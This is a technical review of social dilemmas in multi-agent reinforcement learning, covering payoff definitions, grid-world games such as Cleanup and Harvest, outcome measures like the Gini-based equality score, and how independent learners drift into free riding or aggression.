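# Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Cooperation, Free Riding and the Distribution of Returns

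## Social dilemmas, learning agents and how outcomes are measured

In a social dilemma, each participant gains by defecting, or fears exploitation if it cooperates, yet all do better if all cooperate. Shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems are the usual examples. A crew that overfishes keeps its whole catch and bears only a small part of the damage to the stock. For decades researchers studied such dilemmas with games in which two players each choose one of two moves. Around 2017 they began to use multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Experimenters now put learning agents into simple video-game worlds, reward each agent for its own success, and record whether the group comes to cooperate and how the proceeds are divided.

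*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts multi-agent problems by their rewards. In a cooperative problem, all agents share one reward. In a competitive problem, the rewards sum to zero, so one agent's gain is another's loss. Social dilemmas belong to a third class, mixed-motive problems, in which each agent has its own reward and the agents' interests partly align and partly conflict.

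### Learning from reward, alone and in company

At each time step, a reinforcement learning agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a numerical reward. In an apple-picking world, the observation might be a window of squares around the agent, the actions are moving, turning and firing a beam, and the reward is 1 for each apple. The agent's policy, written π(a|o), gives the probability of each action a after each observation o. The agent tries actions, and the learning algorithm makes those that led to more reward more likely, without being told which action was correct.

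Comparing amounts of reward requires a time horizon, which is set by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, an apple 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of an apple now, and an apple 500 steps away is worth less than 0.01. This discounting matters for shared resources because the benefit of leaving an apple on the tree arrives late.

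Q-learning is one standard algorithm. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s, and after each step it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,]$$

Here r is the reward just received, s′ the state that followed, and α the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes explores by choosing at random. The games below have too many states to list, so a neural network computes the estimates. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly, in the direction that raises expected reward, instead of choosing actions by their estimated values.

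A Markov game extends this to N agents. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function that gives the probability of the next state once all agents have acted, and a separate reward function r^i for each agent i. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the present actions. In most of the games in this field each agent sees only part of the state, so the definition adds an observation function. Agent i tries to maximise

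$$V^i = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r^i_0 + \gamma\, r^i_1 + \gamma^2 r^i_2 + \cdots\right]$$

Here r^i_t is the reward that agent i gets at step t. It depends on the actions of all N agents, which is why a dilemma can arise. Experimenters usually report a simpler quantity, the return, which is the undiscounted sum of the rewards an agent collects in an episode.

Most of the basic experiments use independent learners, each of which runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm on its own rewards and treats the others as part of the environment. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, describe this as a kind of bounded rationality, since the agents do not reason about one another's learning. Independent learning also undermines the mathematical guarantees of the single-agent case, because each agent's environment keeps changing as the others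 learn.

### Greed and fear

In the two-player games each player chooses once to cooperate or to defect. If both cooperate, each gets R, the reward. If both defect, each gets P, the punishment. When one defects against a cooperator, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Leibo and colleagues count the game as a social dilemma when four conditions hold:

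1. R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation beats being the lone cooperator.
3. 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R, which is greed, or P > S, which is fear, or both.

The last condition explains why a player would defect. Under greed, a player defects to exploit the other's cooperation. Under fear, it defects because the other might, which would leave it with S if it cooperated. Three classic games separate these motives. Their payoffs here are from Leibo and colleagues. An equilibrium here is a pair of non-random choices from which neither player gains by changing alone.

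| Game | R | S | T | P | T − R (greed) | P − S (fear) | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | both defect |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 | one defects, the other cooperates |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | both cooperate, or both defect |

*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fixes R at 1 and P at 0 and varies the two differences, T − R and P − S, separately, so that one can test which motive a learning algorithm handles worse.

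This distinction affects what a remedy has to do. In Stag Hunt, two players who already cooperate have no reason to stop, so a remedy only has to get them to start. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can gain by defecting from full cooperation, so a remedy has to counter that incentive for as long as the game lasts.

Some papers define social dilemmas differently. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, call a game a social dilemma only if no cooperative policies form an equilibrium, which excludes Stag Hunt. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) instead uses the price of anarchy, the ratio between the best total payoff the players could reach and the total in their worst equilibrium. It classes any Markov game in which this ratio exceeds 1 as a social dilemma. This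 includes Stag Hunt, where the best total is 8 and the worst equilibrium gives 2. The four conditions above are more common in this literature, and they show the players' motives, which a single ratio does not.

### From single moves to whole policies

Cooperation such as cleaning a river or sparing a fishery takes many steps and comes in degrees, and other agents can see it begin and react. An agent also has to learn how to do it. Leibo and colleagues therefore applied the labels "cooperate" and "defect" to policies instead of actions. Their sequential social dilemma consists of a Markov game and two disjoint sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting. To test a game, an experimenter takes a policy from each set, plays every pairing from the same starting state, and averages the long-run payoffs. These averages serve as R, P, S and T, as if each player had chosen a policy once.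 If they satisfy the four conditions, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

Classifying policies as cooperative or defecting requires judgement. The experimenter picks a measurable behaviour, such as how often an agent fires its beam at others, and sets two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those above the upper one count as defecting, and those in between get no label. The payoff table also omits much of the information about a game. Leibo and colleagues built one game about competing for apples and another about hunting in a pack. Both reduced to a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a factor that encouraged cooperation in one game discouraged it in the other.

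With more than two players the table becomes unwieldy (five players with two choices each already need 32 cells). Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), replaced it with a Schelling diagram, after the economist Thomas Schelling. The diagram rests on a simplification: an agent's payoff depends only on its own choice and on how many others cooperate. Let x be the number of *other* cooperators, from 0 to N − 1. One curve, C(x), shows what an agent earns by cooperating, and the other, D(x), what it earns by defecting. The game is an N-player sequential social dilemma if

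- C(N − 1) > D(0): all cooperating beats all defecting;
- C(N − 1) > C(0): all cooperating beats cooperating alone;
- D(x) > C(x) when x is small (fear), or when x is large (greed), or both.

Papers usually write the curves as R_c(ℓ+1) and R_d(ℓ), where the number in brackets counts all the cooperators in the group. They then state the second condition with R_c(0), which taken literally is the average payoff of cooperators in a group that has none. It makes more sense to read R_c(0) as the lone cooperator's payoff, C(0) above. The definition has lasted well, and *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to teams of large language models.

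Hughes and colleagues call a dilemma intertemporal if, over a short enough horizon, defecting gives an agent the highest return whatever the others do. The harm comes later, so a learner has to connect it with something it did long before.

### Reading a Schelling diagram: the public goods game

In the public goods game, five players each hold a stake of 1 and decide whether to put it into a common pot. The pot triples, and all five share it equally, whether or not they contributed. If all contribute, the pot grows from 5 to 15, and each player receives 3 and nets 2. If none contributes, each nets 0. If x of the other players contribute, a player nets 3(x + 1)/5 − 1 by contributing and 3x/5 by not contributing.

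| Other contributors, x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute, C(x) | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Keep the stake, D(x) | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

Keeping the stake earns 0.4 more than contributing it in every column, because a contributed unit costs its owner 1 and brings back only 0.6. Both fear and greed are therefore present, and the only equilibrium of a single round is that nobody contributes. Yet both rows rise from left to right, since every contribution is worth 3 to the group. A player who keeps its stake in the last column is a free rider and nets 2.4. Du and colleagues also use the diagram to define the minimum viable coalition, which is the smallest number of cooperators who each do better than they would if everybody defected. Here it is two, and each would net 0.2, although either would do better still by free riding on the other's contribution.

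In other games the curves cross. If defection has the higher payoff on the left of the diagram, where few others cooperate, and cooperation has the higher payoff on the right, where many do, the group has a tipping point, as in Stag Hunt. Each agent then does better by cooperating only if enough others cooperate. If the curves cross the other way, as in Chicken, the group tends to settle on a mixture in which some agents do the work and the rest benefit without contributing.

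Experimenters usually repeat the game for many rounds with the same players, so a policy can respond to earlier rounds, for instance by withholding its stake after others have withheld theirs. Some versions also allow partial contributions. In *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, a player who randomizes between contributing and keeping its endowment in effect chooses what share to give.

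### Cleanup, Harvest and the Coin Game

Social dilemmas with many players fall into two broad groups: public goods dilemmas, in which agents must give up some of their own reward to provide something that everyone benefits from, and commons dilemmas, in which agents must limit their use of a shared resource to avoid depleting it. The field has a standard grid-world game for each.

Cleanup is the public goods game of the pair, and Hughes and colleagues introduced it for their experiments on agents that dislike unequal rewards. Five agents collect apples in an orchard at a reward of 1 each. A river some distance away fills with waste, and the more waste it holds the more slowly apples grow; beyond a threshold none grow at all. Each episode starts just past that threshold, so somebody has to leave the orchard and clean before anyone can eat. Cleaning earns nothing. On every step new waste appears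 with probability 0.5, until it covers 40% of the river, which means the work never ends. (The paper's supplement gives the chance of a new apple as 0.125x, with x the river's saturation with waste. That would make pollution good for apples, and the rule in the main text requires the opposite.)

Harvest is the commons game. Apples are again worth 1, and they regrow only near other apples. In the version of Hughes and colleagues an empty spot regrows on each step with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it:

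| Apples nearby | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of regrowth per step | 0 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Average wait, in steps | never | 200 | 50 | 20 |

The waits follow from the probabilities, assuming the neighbouring apples stay where they are. They show that thinning a dense patch slows regrowth only a little, while taking its last apple stops regrowth there for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Even if one agent leaves that apple, the next may take it.

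Cleanup and Harvest (also called Commons or Commons Harvest) both let agents hurt each other with a beam. In the version by Hughes and colleagues, the agent that fires loses 1 point and its target loses 50. In the original commons game, from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), the beam takes no points but removes its target from play for 25 steps. Melting Pot, a widely used test suite from DeepMind, has seven agents in both games, according to *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), and *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) gives the time-out in its Cleanup as 50 steps. Returns reported for "Cleanup" in two papers may therefore not be comparable.

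In the Coin Game, two players move on a 5 by 5 board where coins appear in two colours, one for each player. Picking up any coin gives a player 1, but if the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Players do well if they both keep to their own colours, but average about zero if they take every coin, since each coin taken from the other lowers their combined return by 1. The rules vary between papers. *D3C* (2020) fixes the episode at 500 steps, whereas Lerer and Peysakhovich let it end at random after 500 on average. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives 1 for a coin of the player's own colour and only 0.2 for one of the other colour.

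Researchers need experiments to tell whether such games are dilemmas, because nobody can write down the payoffs of a 1,000-step game in advance. For the Coin Game, Lerer and Peysakhovich trained one set of agents on their own rewards and another on the sum of both players' rewards, then played them against each other. The payoff table rebuilt from their published averages has R = 68, P = 2, T = 109 and S = −56. These payoffs meet all four conditions for a social dilemma, and greed and fear are both large.

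Hughes and colleagues produced their cooperators and defectors by changing the environment. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the others a small share in the group's reward. Both games passed the test. In *SocialJax*, a faster reimplementation of these games, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) went back to training the two types, using group rewards for cooperators and individual rewards for defectors, and averaged the results over 30 episodes. They found greed in Cleanup, where no apples grow until at least three agents cooperate. Once enough do, an extra agent earns more by staying in the orchard. They found fear in Harvest, where a single defector on the open map badly damaged everyone's returns by stripping patches bare, but an agent surrounded by cooperators earned more by cooperating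 too.

SocialJax reports fear without greed in the two-player Coin Game. This contradicts the table from Lerer and Peysakhovich, where a defector facing a cooperator earns 109 against 68, probably because the two teams trained different policies on separate implementations. A Schelling diagram compares only the policies used to produce it. When full cooperation looks stable in Harvest, an agent would not gain by switching to the defecting policy that was tested, but a subtler free rider that takes slightly more than its share and never the last apple might still gain.

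The diagram also treats agents as interchangeable. When agents differ in abilities or rewards, the conditions must hold for each agent separately. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) requires R_i > P_i and R_i > S_i for every agent i, and states the greed and fear conditions for each agent as well.

### Four measures of a group's outcome

Perolat and colleagues proposed four measures for their commons experiment because no single number scores a group of learners with conflicting interests the way return scores a lone learner. Most later work uses some of these measures. Let R^i be agent i's return over an episode of T steps. From here on, R and T no longer denote the payoffs above.

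**Collective return** is the sum of all agents' returns, ΣR^i. Perolat and colleagues call it efficiency and divide it by the length of the episode:

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{i=1}^N R^i}{T}\right]$$

Their text calls this an average over players, but the formula does not divide by the number of players. Other papers do, so a reader comparing papers has to check which version each one used.

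**Sustainability** is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N t^i\right], \qquad t^i = \mathbb{E}[\,t \mid r^i_t > 0\,]$$

Agents that eat at an even pace through 1,000 steps score about 500. If they strip the orchard evenly over the first 200 steps and then have nothing left to eat, they score about 100. The score does not measure how much they ate.

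**Peace** is the average number of agents in play, as opposed to sitting out a time-out:

$$P = N - \frac{\mathbb{E}[K]}{T}$$

K is the total number of steps that all agents spend in time-out during the episode. Twelve agents that never hit one another score 12. In a 1,000-step episode, one hit with a 25-step time-out lowers the score by 0.025. The measure is of no use when the beam fines agents rather than removing them from play, and for Cleanup, Hughes and colleagues instead counted the waste cells that agents cleaned.

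**Equality** is one minus the Gini coefficient, the economists' standard index of inequality:

$$E = 1 - \frac{G}{2N\,W}$$

W is the group's total return. The numerator of G is the sum of the gaps in return between all pairs of agents, with each pair counted twice. For five agents with a total return of 500, the denominator is 2 × 5 × 500 = 5,000.

- Each earns 100. There are no gaps, and E = 1.
- Two cleaners earn 40 each and three harvesters 140 each. Six pairs have a gap of 100; counted twice they add up to 1,200, and 1,200/5,000 = 0.24, so E = 0.76.
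- One agent takes all 500. Four pairs have a gap of 500; counted twice they make 4,000, and 4,000/5,000 = 0.8, so E = 0.2.

The last value, 1/N, is the lowest possible score when no agent's return is negative. This minimum falls as the group grows. It is 0.2 for five agents and about 0.08 for twelve, so a score of 0.2 means less concentration among twelve agents than among five.

The equality measure is meaningful only alongside the collective return, because it doesn't reflect how much the agents collect in total. Five agents who ruin the commons and end with one apple each score a perfect 1. If they all end with none, the score is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

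Different distributions of returns can also have the same E. If one agent receives 220 and the other four receive 70 each, E is 0.76, the same as in the example of the two cleaners with low returns. Only the individual returns show whether a group has one dominant agent or an exploited minority.

The formula breaks down when returns are negative, which can easily happen with fines of 50. Suppose four agents earn 100 each and heavy fines leave the fifth at −300. The total is 100, the gaps add up to 3,200, and E is −2.2. If four agents end at −10 and one at −60, the total itself is negative and E is 1.4, above the value of 1 that represents perfect equality.

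E also depends on the period over which returns are added up. Experimenters usually compute E for each episode and average the results. Suppose one of the five agents takes everything in each episode, but a different one every time. The average is 0.2, the same as if one agent won every episode. But after five episodes each agent has earned 500, so E computed on the totals is 1. To distinguish a group that takes turns from one where the same agents always win, an experimenter has to keep track of which agent is which, add up each agent's returns over many episodes, and then apply the formula.

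## How free riding emerges when each agent learns for itself

In the five-player public goods game, an agent that learns only from its own rewards drifts into free riding whatever the other four do. Let agent i put its stake of 1 into the pot with probability p_i. With the pot tripled and shared as before, agent i expects to net

$$V_i = \tfrac{3}{5}\,(p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + p_4 + p_5) - p_i$$

The slope of this expression in p_i gives the agent's gain from contributing a little more often:

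$$\frac{\partial V_i}{\partial p_i} = \tfrac{3}{5} - 1 = -0.4$$

The slope does not depend on the other players' probabilities, so they affect how much agent i earns but not the direction in which it learns. The slope for the group's total is 3 − 1 = +2, but no agent's reward includes that total.

A policy gradient learner follows the gradient of its own expected return. It typically stores a number θ_i, sets p_i = 1/(1 + e^(−θ_i)) to keep the probability between 0 and 1, and changes θ_i in proportion to −0.4 p_i(1 − p_i). This expression is always negative, so contributions fall towards zero from any starting point. However, it is −0.1 at p_i = 0.5 and only −0.004 at p_i = 0.99, so a group of agents that almost always contribute can look stable for a long time. An experimenter who stops training early may mistake this for a cooperative outcome.

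In practice, the learner has to estimate the slope from sampled rounds. If the other four agents each contribute half the time, their choices alone give agent i's payoff a standard deviation of 0.6, which is larger than the 0.4 difference it needs to detect. A few lucky rounds can push contributions up for a while, but the estimation errors average out and contributions still drift down.

With k players and a multiplier of r, the slope is r/k − 1, which is negative when r is less than k. If the multiplier stays at 3 and the group grows from 5 to 30 players, the loss per unit contributed rises from 0.4 to 0.9. Fines for free riders would add a positive term to the slope, but the rest of this section leaves them out.

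### What a longer game adds

In Cleanup, cleaning makes apples grow later and some distance away, and whichever agent is closest eats them. Du and colleagues describe the general difficulty as temporal credit assignment, or working out which past actions produced a present reward. Q-learning does this slowly, because each update passes value back by only one step. By the time a cleaner eats its first apple, an agent that stayed in the orchard may have eaten several. Delayed harm, such as the collapse of the shared apple stock in Harvest, is just as hard to trace.

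The other agents also change while one agent learns. Suppose an agent has learned that cleaning increases its return when two others also clean. If one of those two then learns to stay in the orchard, the first agent's estimates still reflect the group's earlier behavior. An independent learner treats the other agents as part of the environment, so it sees this change only as a drop in the reward the environment provides.

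Discovering cooperation can be even harder. Guo, Shi and colleagues found that no apples grow in Cleanup until at least three agents cooperate. As a rough illustration, if each of five untrained agents cleans 5% of the time, independently of the rest, then when one cleans, the chance that at least two of the other four are cleaning too is about 1.4%. Cleaning will look useless in nearly all of that agent's early experience. Du and colleagues point out that agents in such games need to coordinate their exploration, and that adding independent noise to each agent's actions doesn't achieve this. They also report the opposing argument that, as a population grows, the constant change in everyone's behaviour can push learners out of habits that would otherwise trap them.

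### Gathering and Wolfpack

In 2017 Leibo and colleagues tested how such conditions shape what agents learn by training pairs of independent learners, each using Q-learning with its own neural network (a deep Q-network). In one game, Gathering, the two agents collect apples that reappear after a fixed delay. Each can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from play for a time. Defection in this game means attacking the rival rather than free riding. A hit earns no reward in itself, so the only reason to attack is to collect apples without competition.

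After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often when apples were slow to reappear or when a hit removed the rival for a long time. They fired much less when apples were plentiful and removal was brief. The fear motive in Gathering arose because two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never does.

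In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The wolves hunted together more as the radius and the bonus for a joint capture increased. Some met first and then hunted as a pair, while in other cases one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

The researchers then varied the agents instead of the environment.

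| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | more aggression | more lone hunting |
| Larger store of past experience (1,000,000 steps instead of 100,000) | less aggression | less lone hunting |
| Larger neural network | more aggression | less lone hunting |

Leibo and colleagues explain the opposite effects of network size by the difficulty of each behaviour. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples peacefully while almost ignoring its rival, but to hit the rival it has to track a moving target. In Wolfpack, cooperating is harder than hunting alone, because a lone wolf can ignore its partner. A peaceful outcome in Gathering may therefore mean only that the agents were too limited to learn aggression, and a more capable learner could become aggressive.

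The effect of discounting is more surprising. Agents that gave more weight to the future defected more in both games, though one might expect them to cooperate more. For Gathering, Leibo and colleagues suggest that aggression works like an investment, because firing takes time now and brings extra apples later. They give no corresponding reason for Wolfpack.

### Starting a collective task and finishing it

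An agent can free ride only if another agent contributes. In many groups nobody starts, because an agent contributing alone would waste its effort. This start-up problem corresponds to fear at the left of a Schelling diagram, where few others contribute. The free-rider problem arises through greed once enough others contribute, which is the right side of the diagram.

Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, separated the two problems in a game called Allelopathic Harvest, where 24 agents eat berries of up to five colours. An agent gets a reward of 2 for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. Agents can also replant, using a beam to turn unripe berries into a colour of their choice. The more berries share a colour, the faster berries of that colour ripen, so everyone does best if the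 whole map has a single colour, even one that few of them prefer. Replanting takes time that an agent could spend eating. A free rider eats berries and never replants.

The experimenters changed two things, the colours at the start of an episode and whether the agents shared a favourite.

| Berries at the start | Agents' tastes | Main obstacle | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| one colour | all the same | none | highest |
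| one colour | four equal groups | unequal rewards | highest |
| five colours, evenly mixed | all the same | free riding | lower |
| five colours, evenly mixed | four equal groups | start-up and free riding | lowest |

When the map began with one colour, the agents learned to leave it alone, even those that preferred another. The third row isolates free riding, because all 24 agents wanted the same colour. They still stopped contributing once it covered about 58% of the berries. Every agent would have gained from a higher share, but each did better by eating and leaving the planting to others. Planting probably also meant giving up more food as ripe berries became more common.

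With four groups, agents replanted over one another's work, attacked each other more and made little progress towards any colour. Köster and colleagues then varied the size of the largest group. Below a certain size, its members hardly contributed to the most common colour. Above it, their contributions rose quickly until free riding again stopped them at about 58%. Some runs with a large group still failed to make progress. Groups whose members all cared equally were generally more successful than groups with a few especially keen members, although the researchers had expected the latter to do well because the keen members might act first and draw the others in.

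Longer training sometimes overcame the start-up problem without outside help. In a population with groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4 agents, each group at first planted its own favourite colour. The blue group, and later the yellow group, switched to planting red, the largest group's favourite. Free riding remained, because even after agents agree on a colour, each still has a reason to let others plant it.

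### When a future state makes contributing pay

Plain learners do cooperate when the future consequences of defection outweigh the immediate gain. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions for this in several kinds of game. It proves that a set of policies is stable under learning if, in every situation an agent can observe, the prescribed action gives the agent a strictly higher discounted return than any alternative. "Stable" means that agents whose value estimates are already close to those for these policies will return to them on average, but the proof does not show that agents starting elsewhere will reach them.

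One of their games adds a second state to the public goods game. The multiplier is r_A in the prosperous state and a smaller r_B in the degraded state. Each defector adds 1/k to the probability that a prosperous group of k becomes degraded at the next step. A degraded group recovers only when every member contributes.

Suppose everyone contributes, and one agent in the prosperous state considers keeping its stake of 1 for a single step. Contributing returns r_A/k immediately. It also avoids a 1/k chance of spending the next step in the degraded state, which would cost the agent r_A − r_B. Since that cost comes one step later, the learner multiplies it by γ. Contributing is better if

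$$\frac{r_A}{k} + \frac{\gamma\,(r_A - r_B)}{k} > 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad k < r_A + \gamma\,(r_A - r_B)$$

Geng and colleagues also require γ(r_A − r_B) to be at least 1, which makes contributing worthwhile in the degraded state too. For five players with r_A = 4 and r_B = 1.5, the first condition becomes 0.8 + 0.5γ > 1, so any discount factor above 0.4 is enough. With the original multiplier of 3, no discount factor is high enough, because the right-hand side of the second inequality stays below 5 even if r_B is barely above 1, its minimum in this game, and γ is almost 1.

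The formula also shows why large groups struggle to cooperate. An agent in a larger group gets back a smaller share of its contribution and has less influence on whether the state degrades. In simulations with 105 agents on a network, r_A = 2.8, r_B = 1.2 and γ = 0.999, the threshold is about 4.4 players per game, and cooperation became less common as games grew larger.

A higher discount factor encourages cooperation only if cooperating increases an agent's later rewards. Cooperating does this in the two-state game, where defection leads to later losses. In Gathering, defection brings more apples later, so a higher discount factor made agents more aggressive.

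### Memory and exploration in two-player games

Geng and colleagues also study the donation game, a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator gives up c so that the other player gains a larger amount b. If the players have no memory of earlier rounds, mutual defection is the only equilibrium in which each player's preferred action really is its best response. Q-learners can still cooperate for long periods, because Q-learning updates only the estimate for the action just taken. Suppose two identical learners are cooperating and their estimates for defection rise above those for cooperation. Both switch together, both earn nothing, their estimates for defection fall, and both return to cooperating. Either would earn b by defecting alone, but with little exploration a learner rarely defects while the other cooperates.

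This pattern persists only if the exploration rate ε is below 1 − √(c/b) and the learners start with high enough value estimates. With b = 2 and c = 1, the limit is about 0.29. Geng and colleagues' formula implies that at ε = 0.01 the agents prefer cooperation more than 99% of the time, while above the limit only defection persists. They attribute this cooperation to too little exploration, since defection would still give each agent a higher return.

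Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, reached a similar conclusion for a different exploration rule, in which an action's probability rises smoothly with its estimated value. They found long phases of apparent cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma that were not equilibria and that a defector could exploit. Earlier mathematical models did not show these phases because they assumed that the learner updates its estimates for all actions at every step. A higher discount factor could also keep the two policies oscillating indefinitely.

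A learner that remembers the last round can cooperate on a sounder basis by using win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov. It cooperates if both players made the same move last time and defects if their moves differed. Suppose both players use this rule and one defects once. The defector gets b in that round and 0 in the next, when both defect, and then both return to cooperation. Had it cooperated, it would have received b − c in each of those two rounds. Cooperation is therefore better if (b − c)(1 + γ) > b, which means the discount factor γ must exceed c/(b − c). With b = 5 and c = 1, any discount factor above 0.25 is enough, but with b = 2 and c = 1, no discount factor below 1 is enough.

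Agents that each learn for themselves do not keep playing tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move. Against a tit-for-tat partner, a patient learner does best by always cooperating and an impatient one by always defecting, so neither has a reason to keep copying.

Always-defect remains stable as well, which raises the question of how learners ever leave it. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, prove that they can, and trace the route. Their learners begin by defecting, but with optimistic estimates of what cooperation would bring:

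1. Mutual defection keeps paying poorly, so the estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls until cooperation looks better there.
2. The learners now alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, because they still defect after cooperating.
3. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls in turn, until they cooperate there too. They have reached win-stay, lose-shift.

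Without exploration, this happens for any starting estimates within the ranges specified in the proof. With exploration, the theorem requires a small learning rate and a small ε, and guarantees only that the learners will, with high probability, reach either win-stay, lose-shift or the alternating policy of the second step. In 100 simulated runs per setting, none of the learners cooperated at ε = 0.2. Deep Q-networks reached win-stay, lose-shift by a similar path.

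The proof depends heavily on self-play. Both players use the same table of estimates, so whenever one becomes willing to cooperate, the other does too. If the players learned independently, the first to switch to cooperation would be exploited. Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and cite earlier simulations in which separate learners still cooperated most of the time.

Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, study two separate learners that never stop exploring. These learners never settle permanently on one policy, so the researchers measure the share of time the learners spend on each. Many studies of pricing algorithms reduce exploration over time, and Meylahn and Schäfer report a criticism from that literature that this may freeze the agents in a cooperative pattern that is an artefact of the schedule. With constant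 exploration, which avoids this problem, cooperation could still dominate. Whether it did depended largely on the gap between an agent's estimates for its two actions at each equilibrium, because random experience can reverse a small gap more easily. A rule based on these gaps predicted the simulated outcomes well, with F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.85 to 0.95.

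Random experience can also help learners escape defection. Geng and colleagues started two learners at mutual defection in a Stag Hunt and varied how many interactions they averaged before each update. Smaller batches made the updates noisier and moved the learners to cooperation faster, while learners with large batches kept defecting. Their simulations of repeated games and changing environments also went from defection to cooperation, but in those the exploration rate fell from 1 to 0.01 during training, the kind of schedule the critics distrust.

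### How far the proofs reach

The proofs cover games whose states can be listed in a short table. All the evidence about worlds where agents must also learn to move, aim or plant comes from simulation.

| Finding | Basis | Size of game |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions fall to zero when r < k | exact derivation for the average update | any number of players, one state |
| Contributing is stable when k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B) | proof of stability near cooperation; simulation from a defecting start | two states; 105 agents simulated |
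| Self-play learners move from always-defect to win-stay, lose-shift | proof | two players, one remembered round |
| Separate learners can cooperate most of the time while still exploring | a theorem on which policies keep recurring, a conjecture that the time shares settle, and simulation | two players, 256 pairs of policies |
| Cooperation without memory is temporary | deterministic approximation and simulation | two players, one state |
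| Scarcity increases aggression in Gathering | simulation | two agents, 1,000 steps |
| Planting stops at about 58% in Allelopathic Harvest | simulation | 24 agents, 8,000 steps |

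## Exclusion, territory and winner-take-all returns

An independent learner's reward does not measure how the group divides its proceeds. The division results from where the agents are, what they can do to one another and who learns first. In 2017 Perolat and colleagues studied this process in the commons game that Harvest is based on.

Each of the twelve agents had its own small deep Q-network, and all of them shared one open orchard. Apples regrow only near other apples, as in Harvest, but with different probabilities: 0.1 per step if more than four remain nearby, 0.05 if three or four do, and 0.01 if one or two do. A gap in a dense patch therefore refills in about 10 steps, and a gap beside the last apple or two in about 100. When one agent hits another with the beam, both lose only time. The target can't eat during its 25-step time-out, and the shooter has to chase and aim.

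An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest slowly enough that the apples kept growing. An agent trained with this algorithm can therefore learn restraint when it also collects the benefit of holding back. With twelve agents, the others eat most of the apples that any one agent leaves.

### Plenty, collapse and recovery

For roughly the first 900 episodes, the orchard stayed full of apples. The agents began by moving at random and eating whatever they ran into, which brought in nearly as much as the group ever collected later. Firing the beam gained them nothing while apples were everywhere, and they soon stopped.

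Meanwhile, each agent was getting better at finding dense patches. From about episode 900, the agents harvested so fast that the stock collapsed in every episode. At the worst point, they emptied the orchard about halfway through the episode, and the group collected less than half as many apples as when it acted at random.

The recovery began around episode 1500. When apples were scarce, agents learned that removing a rival left more for them, and they later fired even when apples were more abundant. Collective return and sustainability rose to slightly above their starting levels, while the peace measure kept falling. Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to time-outs, which reduce the number of agents eating apples at any moment. Each time-out lasts 25 steps, so keeping an average of four of the twelve agents out of play takes 160 hits in a 1,000-step episode (4 × 1,000 / 25).

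The agents had not learned to leave apples for one another. A group trained without the beam ended up with considerably lower sustainability and often exhausted the orchard before the episode ended. The length of the time-out probably helped too, because it exceeds the 10 or 20 steps that a gap in a well-stocked patch needs to refill. An agent that drives off its neighbours can therefore eat and still have apples when they return.

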